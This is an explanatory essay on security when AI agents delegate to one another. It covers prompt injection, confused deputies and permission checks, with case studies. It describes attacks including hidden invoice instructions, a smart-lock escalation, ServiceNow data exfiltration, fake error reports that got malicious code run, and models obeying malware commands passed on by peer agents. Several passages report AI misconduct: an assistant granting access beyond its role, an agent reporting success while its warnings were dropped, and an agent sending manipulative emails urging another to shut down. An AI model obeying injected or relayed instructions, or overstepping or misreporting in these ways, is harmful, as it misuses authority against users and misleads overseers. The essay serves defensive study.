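# Security when AI agents call other agents, and the gradual extension of their permissions

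## Agents, tools and chains of delegation

An AI agent is a language model with surrounding software that lets it plan a step, act through a tool, observe the result and repeat. Agents write and test code, search company records and answer customers. Some pass part of a job to other agents, which may have their own access to files, mailboxes or bank accounts and may pass the work on again. Each handoff raises familiar computer security questions about whom an agent is acting for, whether it can rely on messages from another agent, and how much damage follows if one of them goes wrong. A common response is staged permission, in which an agent starts with little freedom to act and gets more as evidence about it builds up.

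### The agent loop

For Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for Australia's industry department, the loop is what makes something an agent. A chatbot that answers once, or a script that runs a model at a fixed point, does not qualify. The loop lets the system try something, see that it failed and try something else. The model does the planning. A layer of software around it, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and turns the outcomes back into input, and it can also stop and wait for a person's approval. Further software supplies tools and memory. (The word "plan" is shorthand. Reid and colleagues mean only that the system produces output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it.)

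On its own, a language model only produces text. To act, it writes a structured request that names an operation and its details, such as "pay" with a payee and an amount. As Muruaga (2026) describes in *Bounded Agents*, an execution layer then sends the request to whatever carries it out, such as a function on the same machine or a cloud service, and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model reads before producing its next step. The order of these requests emerges as the model processes everything in the context, including documents, tool results and messages from other agents, rather than being fixed in advance.

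The service an agent calls usually requires a credential, which is a password, key or signed token that proves who is calling. A careful developer has the harness attach the credential after the model has written its request, so that the model never sees the credential and cannot leak it. But the service still receives a valid request, whatever in the context led the model to write it.

### Invoice 118

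Suppose Dana, a clerk, is allowed to pay registered suppliers up to $2,000. She asks an assistant, agent A, to pay invoice 118, which is for $1,240. A first calls B, a reader agent, which opens the PDF and returns the supplier's name, the bank details and the amount. A then calls C, a payments agent, whose credential lets it pay anyone up to $50,000.

Dana is the principal, the person the agents act for. A is an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts, and B and C are its sub-agents. The sequence from Dana through A and C to the bank transfer is a delegation chain. Although B does not make the payment, it supplies details used in it, so the transfer depends on B as much as on C.

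C's limit is 25 times Dana's and about 40 times the invoice. Unlike Dana, C can also pay strangers. A gap like this can have an innocent cause, since a firm that sets up one payments agent for everybody will give it a limit high enough for the largest bill anyone has to pay.

### Who hands work to whom

An orchestrator keeps the task and collects the results, as A does. Between peers, one agent passes the whole job to another and drops out. Reid and colleagues found this pattern in customer service, where a router agent picks a specialist and often only one agent is active at a time. The specialist typically receives the full original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding but also passes on any hostile text intact.

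Who owns the agents is a separate question from how they hand work to each other. If Dana's employer runs A, B and C, it can read their instructions, inspect their logs and switch them off. If C belongs to a payments company, the employer has only a contract and whatever C returns. It may have no agreement at all with an agent on the open web.

Agents can also affect one another without anyone having connected them. For example, if two assistants edit the same calendar or codebase for different employees, each will read what the other writes.

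### Two protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises the link between an agent and its tools. A client inside the agent's application requests a list of tools from a server and then calls one. The current version is named after its release date, 2026-07-28. In announcing it, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. The project's roadmap, updated in November, sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next release (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The July version removed sessions, so each request now carries everything the server needs to process it, and the server must not infer anything from earlier requests on the same connection. Each request can also carry the client's name, but the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) states that this name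 is self-reported, that the protocol does not verify it, and that developers should not base security decisions on it. A separate part of the standard covers authorisation, which, according to the roadmap, currently "assumes a person with a browser at consent time". A standard way for a server to recognise an agent acting for an absent user, or a sub-agent with less authority than its parent, is still to come. A payment server that receives C's call can therefore check C's credential, but MCP gives it no standard way to establish that the request began with a clerk whose limit is $2,000.

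The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardises how one agent communicates with another. Google launched it in April 2025, and it now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that also hosts MCP. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) summarises the protocol as four objects. An Agent Card is a file that describes what an agent does, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A Task is the unit of work, with an identifier and a state such as working, completed or rejected. A Message carries text or data, and an Artifact is what the task produces. The calling agent sees only these objects, not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. If an outside company ran C, A would reach it through A2A, and C might in turn reach the bank through MCP. Version 1.0, the first stable version, dates from March 2026. The integration company MuleSoft still implements it in a connector updated in November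 (*A2A Connector Release Notes*, 2026).

A2A partly addresses the security problem. An owner can sign a card cryptographically so that a reader can detect tampering. Ghumare (2026) points out in the second part of *A2A v1.0* that a valid signature does not show whether the organisation behind the key should be trusted with work. The card's text also goes into the calling model's context, where it can influence the model like any other text. A2A also lets a task pause when it lacks an authorisation, although the pause does not grant one. If C paused in this way, A could pause its own task and pass the request up to Dana.

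The amount of agent-to-agent traffic is hard to estimate. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the A2A protocol and describes live uses, such as Huawei's phone assistant, which hands long-running tasks to agents inside apps. Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, found that as of mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents to one another on purpose. The main exception was coding tools that start their own worker agents. Both sources have limits. The foundation promotes the protocol, and companies can back a standard with little commitment, while the consultations covered only a selection of firms. Both accounts are probably right, because big platforms have begun to connect agents across company lines while ordinary firms mostly have several agents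 that do not call each other.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent treats as an instruction even though no principal gave it. In the indirect form, the attacker never talks to the agent, but plants the text in something the agent will read for somebody else, such as an email, a web page or an invoice. For example, an attacker might try to redirect a payment by adding instructions to an invoice, in small white type, to send the money to a different account.

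Older software has a good defence against the same trick. A database accepts a query with empty slots and treats whatever fills them as values, even if the text is spelled like a command. A language model has no such slots. The harness joins the developer's instructions, Dana's request and the text of the PDF into one sequence, and the model computes its next output from all of it. Markers show which part came from whom, and developers train models to give precedence to their own parts and the user's. That training makes the model less likely to obey a stray sentence, but it does not add a component that checks where a sentence came from before letting it influence the output.

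Better training may not remove the difficulty entirely, because an agent has to let documents influence what it does. For example, the bank details on an invoice ought to determine where the money goes. But either a supplier or a thief could write "Please note our new account number", and the agent can't tell which from the wording. It needs a fact from outside the document, such as the account number in the supplier register.

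Tests of defences support this pessimism when the attacker can adapt. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence and changes the wording until something gets through. A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks, and a filter can do well on the list while stopping little else. According to an SC Media article by a practitioner at the security firm Sophos, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, and human attackers achieved a 100% bypass rate. This second-hand figure shows that determined people got past the defences, but it doesn't measure the chance that any one malicious invoice works. For a payments agent, the attackers' eventual success is still more worrying than the odds for a single invoice, since a thief can send as many invoices as he likes.

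The evidence from outside the laboratory is less alarming so far. The same article cites an April 2026 Google study that searched a large archive of public web pages and found embedded injections ranging from pranks to attempts to steal data. Malicious attempts rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the study's count doesn't show how many agents obeyed them. According to the article, the best-known successful attacks were still research demonstrations.

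### Competence, affordance and authority

If nobody can guarantee that the model will ignore a planted instruction, it matters a great deal what the agent is able to do after obeying one. "Able" is ambiguous, though. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, split it in three:

- **Competence** is what the agent can infer or plan.
- **Affordance** is what actions its software makes expressible, for instance by offering it a payment tool.
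- **Authority** is what effects the surrounding systems will actually permit on the user's behalf.

Competence, affordances and authority can change independently. Replacing C's model with a stronger one raises its competence, but the bank's limit stays at $50,000. A tool for editing the supplier register adds to C's affordances, but if the register refuses C's credential, the tool produces only error messages. The reverse case is easier to overlook: C's credential may permit closing the account even though none of C's tools can do it. That authority goes unused until somebody adds such a tool or steals the credential.

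A permission is the authority to perform an operation on a resource, within any limits attached to it. It limits an agent only if something outside the model enforces it. If the rule "Never pay more than $2,000" appears only in C's instructions, other text in the model's context can override it. A policy enforcement point is software outside the model that allows or refuses each action. If it applies the same rule and every payment has to pass through it, the limit holds whatever the model outputs.

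Muruaga's whole argument rests on this difference. An injected instruction can make an agent send documents out of the company only if the agent has a way to send them, so he treats the consequences of injection as a problem of how organisations allot authority as well as of how to make models harder to fool. The reasoning is sound and does not depend on any benchmark. But he concedes that an agent needs some authority to be useful, and that limiting this authority does not determine which permitted action is right. Suppose C had only Dana's authority. A check against the supplier register would then stop a payment to a thief's unregistered account, but not a payment of $1,240 to the wrong registered supplier.

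SC Media describes a rule of thumb, the Agents Rule of Two, that an agent should combine at most two of three properties: processing untrusted input, reaching sensitive systems and changing things in the outside world. The rule is harder to apply when a job is split among agents. Suppose agent A delegates to sub-agents B and C. B only reads untrusted PDFs, while C reaches the bank and moves money but never opens a PDF. Each sub-agent follows the rule, but A sends B's output to C, so the chain as a whole has all three properties.

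The handling of invoice 118 can go wrong at several points along the chain. B may misread the PDF or repeat a planted instruction as if it were a finding. A may pass on a payee that Dana never approved. C may trust a well-formed request from a familiar assistant and use its own $50,000 authority for something Dana has no right to order. Security engineers call an agent in that position a confused deputy. If the money goes to the wrong place, somebody has to work out which of the three agents to stop.

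The other question is when C should be allowed to pay without a person approving each transfer. If Dana has to confirm every payment, the agents save her little time, and after two hundred correct ones she will probably click "approve" without looking. If she confirms none, a single successful injection can cost the firm up to $50,000 before anyone notices, or more if C can pay twice. A long run of correctly paid invoices shows that C is competent, but mostly on invoices that nobody had tampered with, so it is weak grounds for letting C pay without her approval.

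## How an agent is led to misuse its authority for another

The confused deputy problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an ordinary program that destroyed a company's billing records for a user who had no right to touch them. In the invoice example, agent C has the same weakness because nothing makes it check whether the person behind a request was allowed to order the payment.

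### Hardy's compiler

Around 1977 Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded which language features people used in a statistics file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The billing file was also in SYSX. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, found it valid and let the compiler overwrite the billing file.

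None of the obvious fixes would have worked well. The compiler could have blocked writing outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have blocked writing to any file in SYSX, but someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. Blocking the billing file by name would have meant editing the compiler each time a new sensitive file appeared.

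Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user who started it. It needed the licence to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it could not specify which one a given write relied on. The operating system therefore allowed any write that either one covered. Hardy adds that the code had been correct until the staff granted the licence.

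A confused deputy is therefore a component that has legitimate authority and is led by another party's input to use it for that party, who lacks the authority. The compiler's licence is an example of what later writers call ambient authority, a standing permission that applies regardless of who makes a request or what it is for. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* credits that term to Mark Miller and Dean Tribble.

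Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats", that is, state which authority it was using. This would have protected the billing file, but some programs needed more than two hats, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a resource and authorise their holder to use it. Instead of typing a file name, the user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. He couldn't give it one for the billing file because he didn't have one. Tokens whose authority shrinks at each handoff apply a similar idea to agents. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, rejects the idea that capabilities and ordinary access lists are two ways of writing down the same permissions, which it calls the Equivalence Myth. Hardy's story supports their view, since the trouble arose because the file's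 name came from one party and the permission to write to it from another.

The confused deputy problem is harder to fix in a language model than in the compiler. Tymshare's programmers knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could attach the right authority to each. In an agent, one model produces every request from one mixed context. If the model had to choose which authority to use, an injected sentence could influence the choice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, suggests treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". According to The Record, the NCSC holds that the traditional fixes for confused deputies don't carry over to language models. That seems right about the model itself, but it leaves open what the software around the model can do.

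### Injection, theft and overreach

Prompt injection is one way to confuse a deputy, but a plain request can also do it. The security company Quarkslab built a medical assistant with a tool that fetched a patient's history by number. A logged-in patient asked for somebody else's history and got it. When Quarkslab added a standing instruction to serve only the current patient, the same request failed. But a hidden comment in an uploaded web page, disguised as a note about a diabetes study, still got the model to disclose the records.

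Quarkslab stopped the injection by changing the tool to compare the requested number with the logged-in patient's number and refuse if they differed. The injection then failed even after Quarkslab restored the weaker instructions. This check doesn't depend on the model. The test used Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, so the ease of the attack is only weak evidence about current models.

Tricking an agent into misusing its authority is different from stealing its credential. A thief who copies C's key can call the bank himself, and the firm can stop him by replacing the key. Replacing the key doesn't stop an attacker who tricks C, because he never holds the key and can trick C into using the new one too.

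An agent can also overreach with no attacker involved. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes a test assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant access directly. A server can refuse such a call by checking the assistant's permissions. That check doesn't stop a confused deputy, which has the permission it misuses. Vuppala's assistant would have come close to being a confused deputy if his team had let it use an administrator's account.

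### The $40,000 request

Suppose Dana's employer lets its agents call one another directly, and the PDF of invoice 118 contains a hidden line calling for an overdue balance of $40,000 to be paid at once through the payments agent, C. The reader agent, B, takes the line as an instruction and sends C a request with an account number and an amount. The bank checks C's credential, which covers the payment, and sends the money.

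B had no authority to pay anyone. C stayed within its limit, and the bank received a valid order. Dana may pay only registered suppliers, and only up to $2,000, but B's message didn't include either restriction.

The argument that delegation between agents invites this kind of misuse has three premises:

- Agents hold broad standing credentials.
- The receiving agent treats a request from another agent as sanctioned.
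- The requester's identity gets lost on the way.

There are good reasons to expect agents to hold broad credentials, but little data. Wing Security, a vendor writing in The Hacker News, describes company-wide agents that log in through shared, long-lived accounts with more access than any single user needs. It gives no figures, and it sells a product for the problem. Vuppala also mentions the temptation to give an agent a shared administrator account, because it makes demonstrations run smoothly. The Decentralized Identity Foundation traces the habit of sharing credentials to access lists. Someone who wants to pass on access to a file has to ask its owner to edit the list, and if the owner is away, it is easier to share a password. Many firms probably give agents broad shared credentials, but not all do, and one of the attacks below succeeded on a platform where agents act with the permissions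 of whoever is using them.

### The smart lock

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated home to demonstrate that agents act on one another's requests. The simulation ran on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which each agent broadcasts its messages to all the others. The home already had a smart-lock agent with a tool for unlocking doors. The user then installed a third-party web browser that came with a search agent, which could search Google but had no access to the lock.

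In one attack, the maker of a search agent hid a line in the agent's standing instructions telling it to have the front door unlocked before every search. When the user searched for something, the search agent broadcast a request for help with the door, and the smart-lock agent unlocked it. A search agent without the hidden line could also get the door unlocked if it retrieved a web page containing a similar instruction. Ji and colleagues also made such attacks work on standard AutoGen and on a framework where agents message each other one to one.

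These demonstrations have no success rates, and Ji and colleagues didn't compare older and newer models on them, so they don't show whether newer models are more likely to question a request from a peer. AppOmni's test of ServiceNow's agents, described below, doesn't show this either. A model's own resistance does stop some attacks. In a separate test with a single unprotected agent, instructions planted in tool results succeeded between 7% and 46% of the time, depending on the kind of harm.

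Better models may well catch the smart-lock trick, since a search agent has no reason to deal with the front door. The $40,000 request is harder to catch. Paying suppliers is C's job and passing on invoice details is B's, so the message looks normal. To question it usefully, C would need to know that Dana had asked for a payment of $1,240, which it couldn't learn just by being more sceptical. C could ask B to confirm, but B would be working from the same poisoned PDF.

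### ServiceNow's agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal requests, such as IT tickets. In 2025 Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested ServiceNow's agent platform, Now Assist. By default, agents that a customer publishes to the same channel join one team and can discover each other. If one agent can't finish a task, the platform looks for another that can.

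Costello created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's. In the description of a new ticket, he wrote an instruction to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into the new one, and to find other agents if the agent reading it couldn't do so. An administrator then ran a ticket-categorising agent on it. The platform brought in a second agent, which could read and update records, and the confidential text ended up in the new ticket, where Costello's user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was enabled throughout. In other trials, Costello got the agents to make a malicious user an administrator.

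This was a researcher's test with several agents, and AppOmni (2025), which sells a monitoring product for such attacks, reports no real ones. But ServiceNow confirmed to Costello that the agents had behaved as intended, and it changed only its documentation. Costello advises customers to keep powerful and harmless agents in separate teams and to have a person confirm each sensitive action.

Wing Security complains that logs name the agent and not the person who asked, but the ServiceNow case shows a different gap. By default, ServiceNow's agents run with the rights of the user who started the interaction, so the platform did keep track of that user, who was the administrator. It lost track of who had written the instruction, a person with almost no rights. Passing Dana's name along the chain would give C similarly limited help, because C would learn who had started the task but not that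 a stranger had written the order for $40,000.

### Meta's support assistant

Real attackers took over Instagram accounts by exploiting Meta's assistant for locked-out users. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a video in which a hacker gives the assistant a target's username and asks it to link a new email address. The takeovers coincided with the loss of several prominent accounts, including the Obama White House's. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, remarked that this hardly qualified as prompt injection. The attackers did not need to hide an instruction in a document or override anything.

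Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in its *Incident Notification* (2026) that the system failed to check that the email address a person supplied matched the one on the account, and sent password reset links to strangers. The attackers could not get into accounts that had two-factor authentication. Meta discovered the problem on 31 May 2026 and disabled the tool the same day. According to a Maine filing cited in Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), the attacks began around 17 April and Meta notified at least 20,225 people. Meta calls its count for Nebraska an upper bound because some of those notified may have reset their own passwords.

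In the letter, Meta says that the assistant "worked properly" and blames a bug in a separate code path. Tymshare could have said the same of its compiler. Meta's recovery system could send a reset link for any account, and it used that authority for people who had no claim to the account. Meta describes a single assistant rather than a chain of agents, but one component with too much authority and a missing check is enough to create a confused deputy. Each additional agent adds another place where the check can be missing.

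### The intersection rule

The natural remedy is the intersection rule, which lets an agent do only what both it and the requester may do. In Hardy's story, the operating system allowed whatever either the compiler or the user could do, which is the union of their permissions. If P(C) is the set of payments C may make and P(Dana) the set Dana may order, then C, working for Dana, may make only the payments in P(C) ∩ P(Dana). Here the intersection is P(Dana), so the $40,000 transfer fails because both the amount and the payee fall outside what Dana may order. Quarkslab's repaired tool applies the same rule to medical records.

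Everything then depends on who counts as the requester. Three candidates give different results:

| Case | Person who started the task | Agent that sent the request | Author of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 invoice | Dana: stopped | B: stopped | Thief: stopped |
| Smart lock | Householder: allowed | Search agent: stopped | Maker of the search agent: stopped |
| ServiceNow | Administrator: allowed | Categorising agent, with the administrator's rights: allowed | Low-privilege user: stopped |
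| Instagram | Attacker: stopped | None | Attacker: stopped |

Checking the rights of the person who started the task is the easiest option to build, and it works well when that person has few rights. It doesn't protect a householder, who is allowed to unlock the door, or an administrator, who may do nearly anything. Checking the rights of the agent that sent the request can block legitimate requests too. People hand work to C because the other agents can't pay, so the check would reject the orchestrator A's legitimate payment requests if A has no payment rights. A rights check would have stopped the Instagram attackers only if Meta had known who they were. An account recovery service deals with people who can't log in, so it has to identify them by the address on file, and Meta's system didn't check that address.

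The intersection rule also causes a difficulty in Hardy's own example. Users had no right to write to the statistics file, so the compiler could not have kept its statistics if the operating system had applied the rule to every write. C may similarly need to update a ledger that Dana can't edit. Ordinary code should decide which of C's actions are for Dana and which are for the firm, since injected text can sway the model. C must also be able to look up Dana's rights. That is feasible inside one firm, but as Reid and colleagues point out, a company's control over the agents involved ends at its own boundary.

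### Following the path instead

Judging a request by who wrote the instruction behind it gives the right answer in all four cases, but software can't generally tell which sentence in a model's context produced a given request. SEAgent, a defence built by Ji and colleagues, uses a cruder method based on mandatory access control, in which central rules govern every action and the agents can't waive them. Someone first labels each tool, agent and database, for example by how sensitive it is and whether its content comes from a verified source. In the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. As a task runs, SEAgent draws a graph of which component passed information to which. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for forbidden paths and allows the call if it finds none.

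One of SEAgent's rules blocks calls to any tool above low sensitivity when the call path begins at an unverified agent, no matter how many trusted agents lie in between. In the smart-lock case, the path ran from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool, and SEAgent blocked the call. Ji and colleagues tested this only in that scenario because they lacked a large benchmark of attacks between agents.

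The larger tests used single agents. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. This result follows almost directly from SEAgent's design, because the attacks lead from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool and the rules block that path whatever the wording. Rephrasing an attack therefore doesn't help, which is an advantage over filters that try to recognise hostile text. However, the result assumes that the sources and tools are labelled correctly.

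It's less clear how much legitimate work SEAgent's rules would block when agents cooperate, because Ji and colleagues switched off the labels and rule enforcement for their multi-agent test. In that test, SEAgent completed more goals than an unprotected system on both travel tasks (74% against 72%) and mortgage tasks (63% against 52%), but these figures mostly reflect how it manages memory.

Invoice 118 suggests that the number could be large. Another of the rules denies sensitive actions that follow from unverified outside content, such as a supplier's PDF. It would stop the $40,000 payment, but also the correct one for $1,240. If the firm changed "deny" to "ask", Dana would have to confirm every payment again. The two false alarms in the single-agent tests had the same cause. In both, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues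 suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the alarms but also extend trust to a site that anyone can edit.

### Misuse within the requester's rights

If the firm loosens the path rules so that invoices can get paid, the intersection rule still holds C to Dana's limits. But a thief who controls a registered supplier's account can stay within those limits and take the same $40,000 by submitting twenty false invoices for $2,000 each, unless the firm also caps the total.

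Ji and colleagues give an example involving CaMeL, a defence that uses two models. One plans the steps from the user's request alone, and the other reads untrusted text but can't change the plan. A householder asked the system to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added a line to the message giving his own ID as the guest's, so the system gave him access instead. The householder was entitled to admit a guest and had asked for these steps, so granting access did not violate the intersection rule.

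As with a changed account number on an invoice, the remedy is an independent record to check against, in this case a list of the family's IDs. Sometimes no such record exists, as with a new supplier's first invoice. *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that the NCSC advises limiting the damage an attack can do, and reconsidering the use of a language model where the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

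## How false instructions and errors spread between agents

In the invoice example, a thief's order for $40,000 reached the payments agent, C, because the reader agent, B, repeated it. B would pass on an honest mistake in the same way. If it misread $1,240 as $12,400, its message to C would look just as normal. Agents can also agree on a wrong answer, or pass private information to someone who has no right to it.

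Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argues that protecting each agent separately can't stop threats that arise from how agents interact. Agents need free-form messages to handle tasks nobody planned for, but these messages can contain almost anything. The best support for this argument comes from experiments in which groups of agents carried out hostile instructions that the same models refused when a user gave them directly.

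### Instructions that copy themselves

Early work treated hostile instructions much like computer viruses. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari planted text that told an agent to do something harmful and to repeat the text, so that the next agent would read it too. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov report that such text led systems using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to leak data or produce scams and malware more than 80% of the time. They also describe a self-copying email that Cohen and colleagues sent through a simulated company whose mail programs used language models. The email extracted confidential data as it spread, although its success depended on the model and on how the mail programs looked up old messages.

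An instruction of this kind has to be copied at every handoff, so a filter can look for the repetition. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that compares each new email with the earlier thread. The attack Triedman and colleagues developed needs no copying, because a single false report to the orchestrator is enough.

### A false error report

Agents in a chain exchange results, such as the text of a file, and status reports, such as "done" or "access denied". An orchestrator uses the status reports to choose its next step. Triedman and colleagues planted a fake error message in a file, claiming that the file would open only if run as a program. The file-reading agent reported this as the result of trying to open the file. The orchestrator had no sign that an outsider had written the message, so it gave the file to an agent that could run code. That agent ran the file, which gave the attacker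 control of the machine.

The orchestrator accepts the message because it has to act on error reports to recover from problems such as a missing file or an expired password.

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks. They ran AutoGen and MetaGPT with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Crew AI with the two GPT models. In the main test, the user asked the system to look at a web page, which led it to download a malicious file. The researchers varied the wording of the request and the format of the error, and tested each combination ten times. For comparison, they also asked the systems directly to run malicious code and tried three older injection wordings. The table shows the share of trials in which the malicious code ran.

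| Framework and coordination method | False error report | Direct request | Older injection wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 26% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | 1% | No figure |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 58% | 6% | 1% |
| Crew AI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 50% | 0% |

Triedman and colleagues report these averages, but their results for individual models average somewhat higher, between about 49% and 77%, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

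GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked it to directly, but the false error report got it to do so in 58% to 90% of runs, depending on the set-up. The Gemini models ran it about 40% of the time when a user asked, so their results are weaker evidence that a chain of agents adds risk. In MetaGPT, asking directly worked slightly more often than the false report.

The near-zero results in the last column mean only that the older wordings of prompt injection failed, probably because they looked like attacks. The systems were still vulnerable to a fake error message, which is also a prompt injection and probably worked because it looked routine.

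In several runs, one agent recognised the danger and the system went ahead anyway. One AutoGen coding agent refused to write the malicious program, but the file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a note not to run it, and a third agent ran it. In some Crew AI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which never received the warnings and told the coding agent to run the code.

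The success rate also depended on how the attack arrived. It fell to around 20% in AutoGen when a single web page held both the message and the program, and MetaGPT ran a malicious file already on the computer only 3% of the time. These figures come from particular frameworks with 2024 models, so they are poor predictors for a current product, but any orchestrator that acts on its agents' reports has the same weakness.

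### The same command from another agent

If a model refuses a dangerous command from a person, it might still accept it from another agent. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They delivered a command to install malware by three routes:

- A user typed it, and 17 of the 18 models ran it at least once.
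- Hidden text in a document contained it, and 15 models ran it.
- One agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent, and all 18 models ran it.

A model counted as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded, out of six prompts with up to three runs each. So the 17 in 18 for the first route doesn't mean that a given attempt had a 94% chance of succeeding. The third route also looks stronger on a stricter measure, since its most effective prompt worked on every model, while the most effective document prompt worked on 78%.

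The claim that models obey other agents after refusing people rests on very few cases. Only Llama 4 resisted the command when it came from a user. Llama 4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted it when it came from a document, and all three ran it when another agent sent it.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as trustworthy, but their design allows another explanation. The first agent removed the urgent, bullying text around the command before passing it on, and the second agent's only job was to run what it received. The cleaner wording and narrower role could account for the result without any special trust in agents. Distinguishing between the explanations would require sending the second agent the same bare command under a user's name. The danger to whoever runs the system is similar either way, because the handoff removes the clues that might have prompted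 a refusal.

Passing a request from one agent to another can also remove the attack. In a follow-up with three models, Lupinacci and colleagues replaced full access to the computer's command line with a tool for testing network connections. Attacks that came through the user or a document still worked, because the models put the attacker's command into the tool's input along with a network address. When one agent passed the request to another, the second agent picked out the address and dropped the rest. The attack worked again on all three models when the tool was a file search that could also launch programs. The capabilities of the receiving agent's tool therefore matter at least as much as who sent the request.

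### Agents with memories and mailboxes

Newer models can fall for similar tricks when they run for weeks with real accounts. In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own cloud computers, email accounts and lasting memories, and connected them to the chat service Discord. Two agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw software, and the set-up went against its security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people message an agent directly. The study aimed to find failures, not to measure how often they happen.

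One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to it in memory, but the researcher could still edit the document. He later added "holidays" with special rules, including one on which Ash should try to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time. After each refusal the researcher reworded the rule, and eventually Ash complied in every case. It sent manipulative emails urging another agent, Flux, to shut down, and it shared the constitution with a third agent without being told to.

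Here a saved link carried the instruction from one session to the next, so the attacker didn't have to send it again. The later additions may have looked legitimate because Ash had helped write the document. Sharing the link also meant the rules could reach other agents, although that alone doesn't show that those agents would obey them.

In another test, a researcher asked an agent to broadcast a fake system update containing disguised instructions for other agents. The agent decoded the text, identified it as an attempt to steal data and refused. It also refused more than 14 variations. As in Triedman and colleagues' experiments, obvious attacks failed while instructions that looked like ordinary work succeeded.

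Agents can receive both useful tips and planted rules through the same chat, so telling them to distrust everything from other agents would deprive them of useful advice. One of the Claude agents, Doug, had learned how to download research papers and explained it to the other, Mira. Some of Doug's advice failed on Mira's computer, so the two compared their set-ups until Mira found a method that worked.

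### Honest mistakes and structured handoffs

An honest error can spread from agent to agent, which Reid and colleagues call a cascading reliability failure. One agent gets something wrong, and the next accepts the result because it looks like any other input. Agents also tend to check their own part of a job and lose track of the whole. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that chain, a flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

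Small error rates compound when several agents work on one job. If five agents each do their part correctly 95% of the time, the whole job comes out right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), assuming that errors are independent, that no agent catches another's mistake, and that any one error spoils the result. Reid and colleagues suggest first asking whether the job needs autonomous agents. Reading three details from an invoice and looking up a supplier could be a fixed sequence of steps, with a language model used only for the reading.

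When agents must pass work on, a structured handoff replaces free text with a form with set fields. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends the booking agent a sentence that leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. With a form, those two fields would be empty, and the booking agent would stop and ask for the missing details.

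A form also makes injection harder, because a paragraph of hidden instructions doesn't fit in a field for a supplier number. The form checks that a value is present and has the right format, but a false value, such as $40,000 in the amount field, can still pass. The form also can't detect missing information unless the sender leaves the field empty when it doesn't know the answer. If the chatbot guesses "head office", the form is complete and the contractor gets the same wrong flight.

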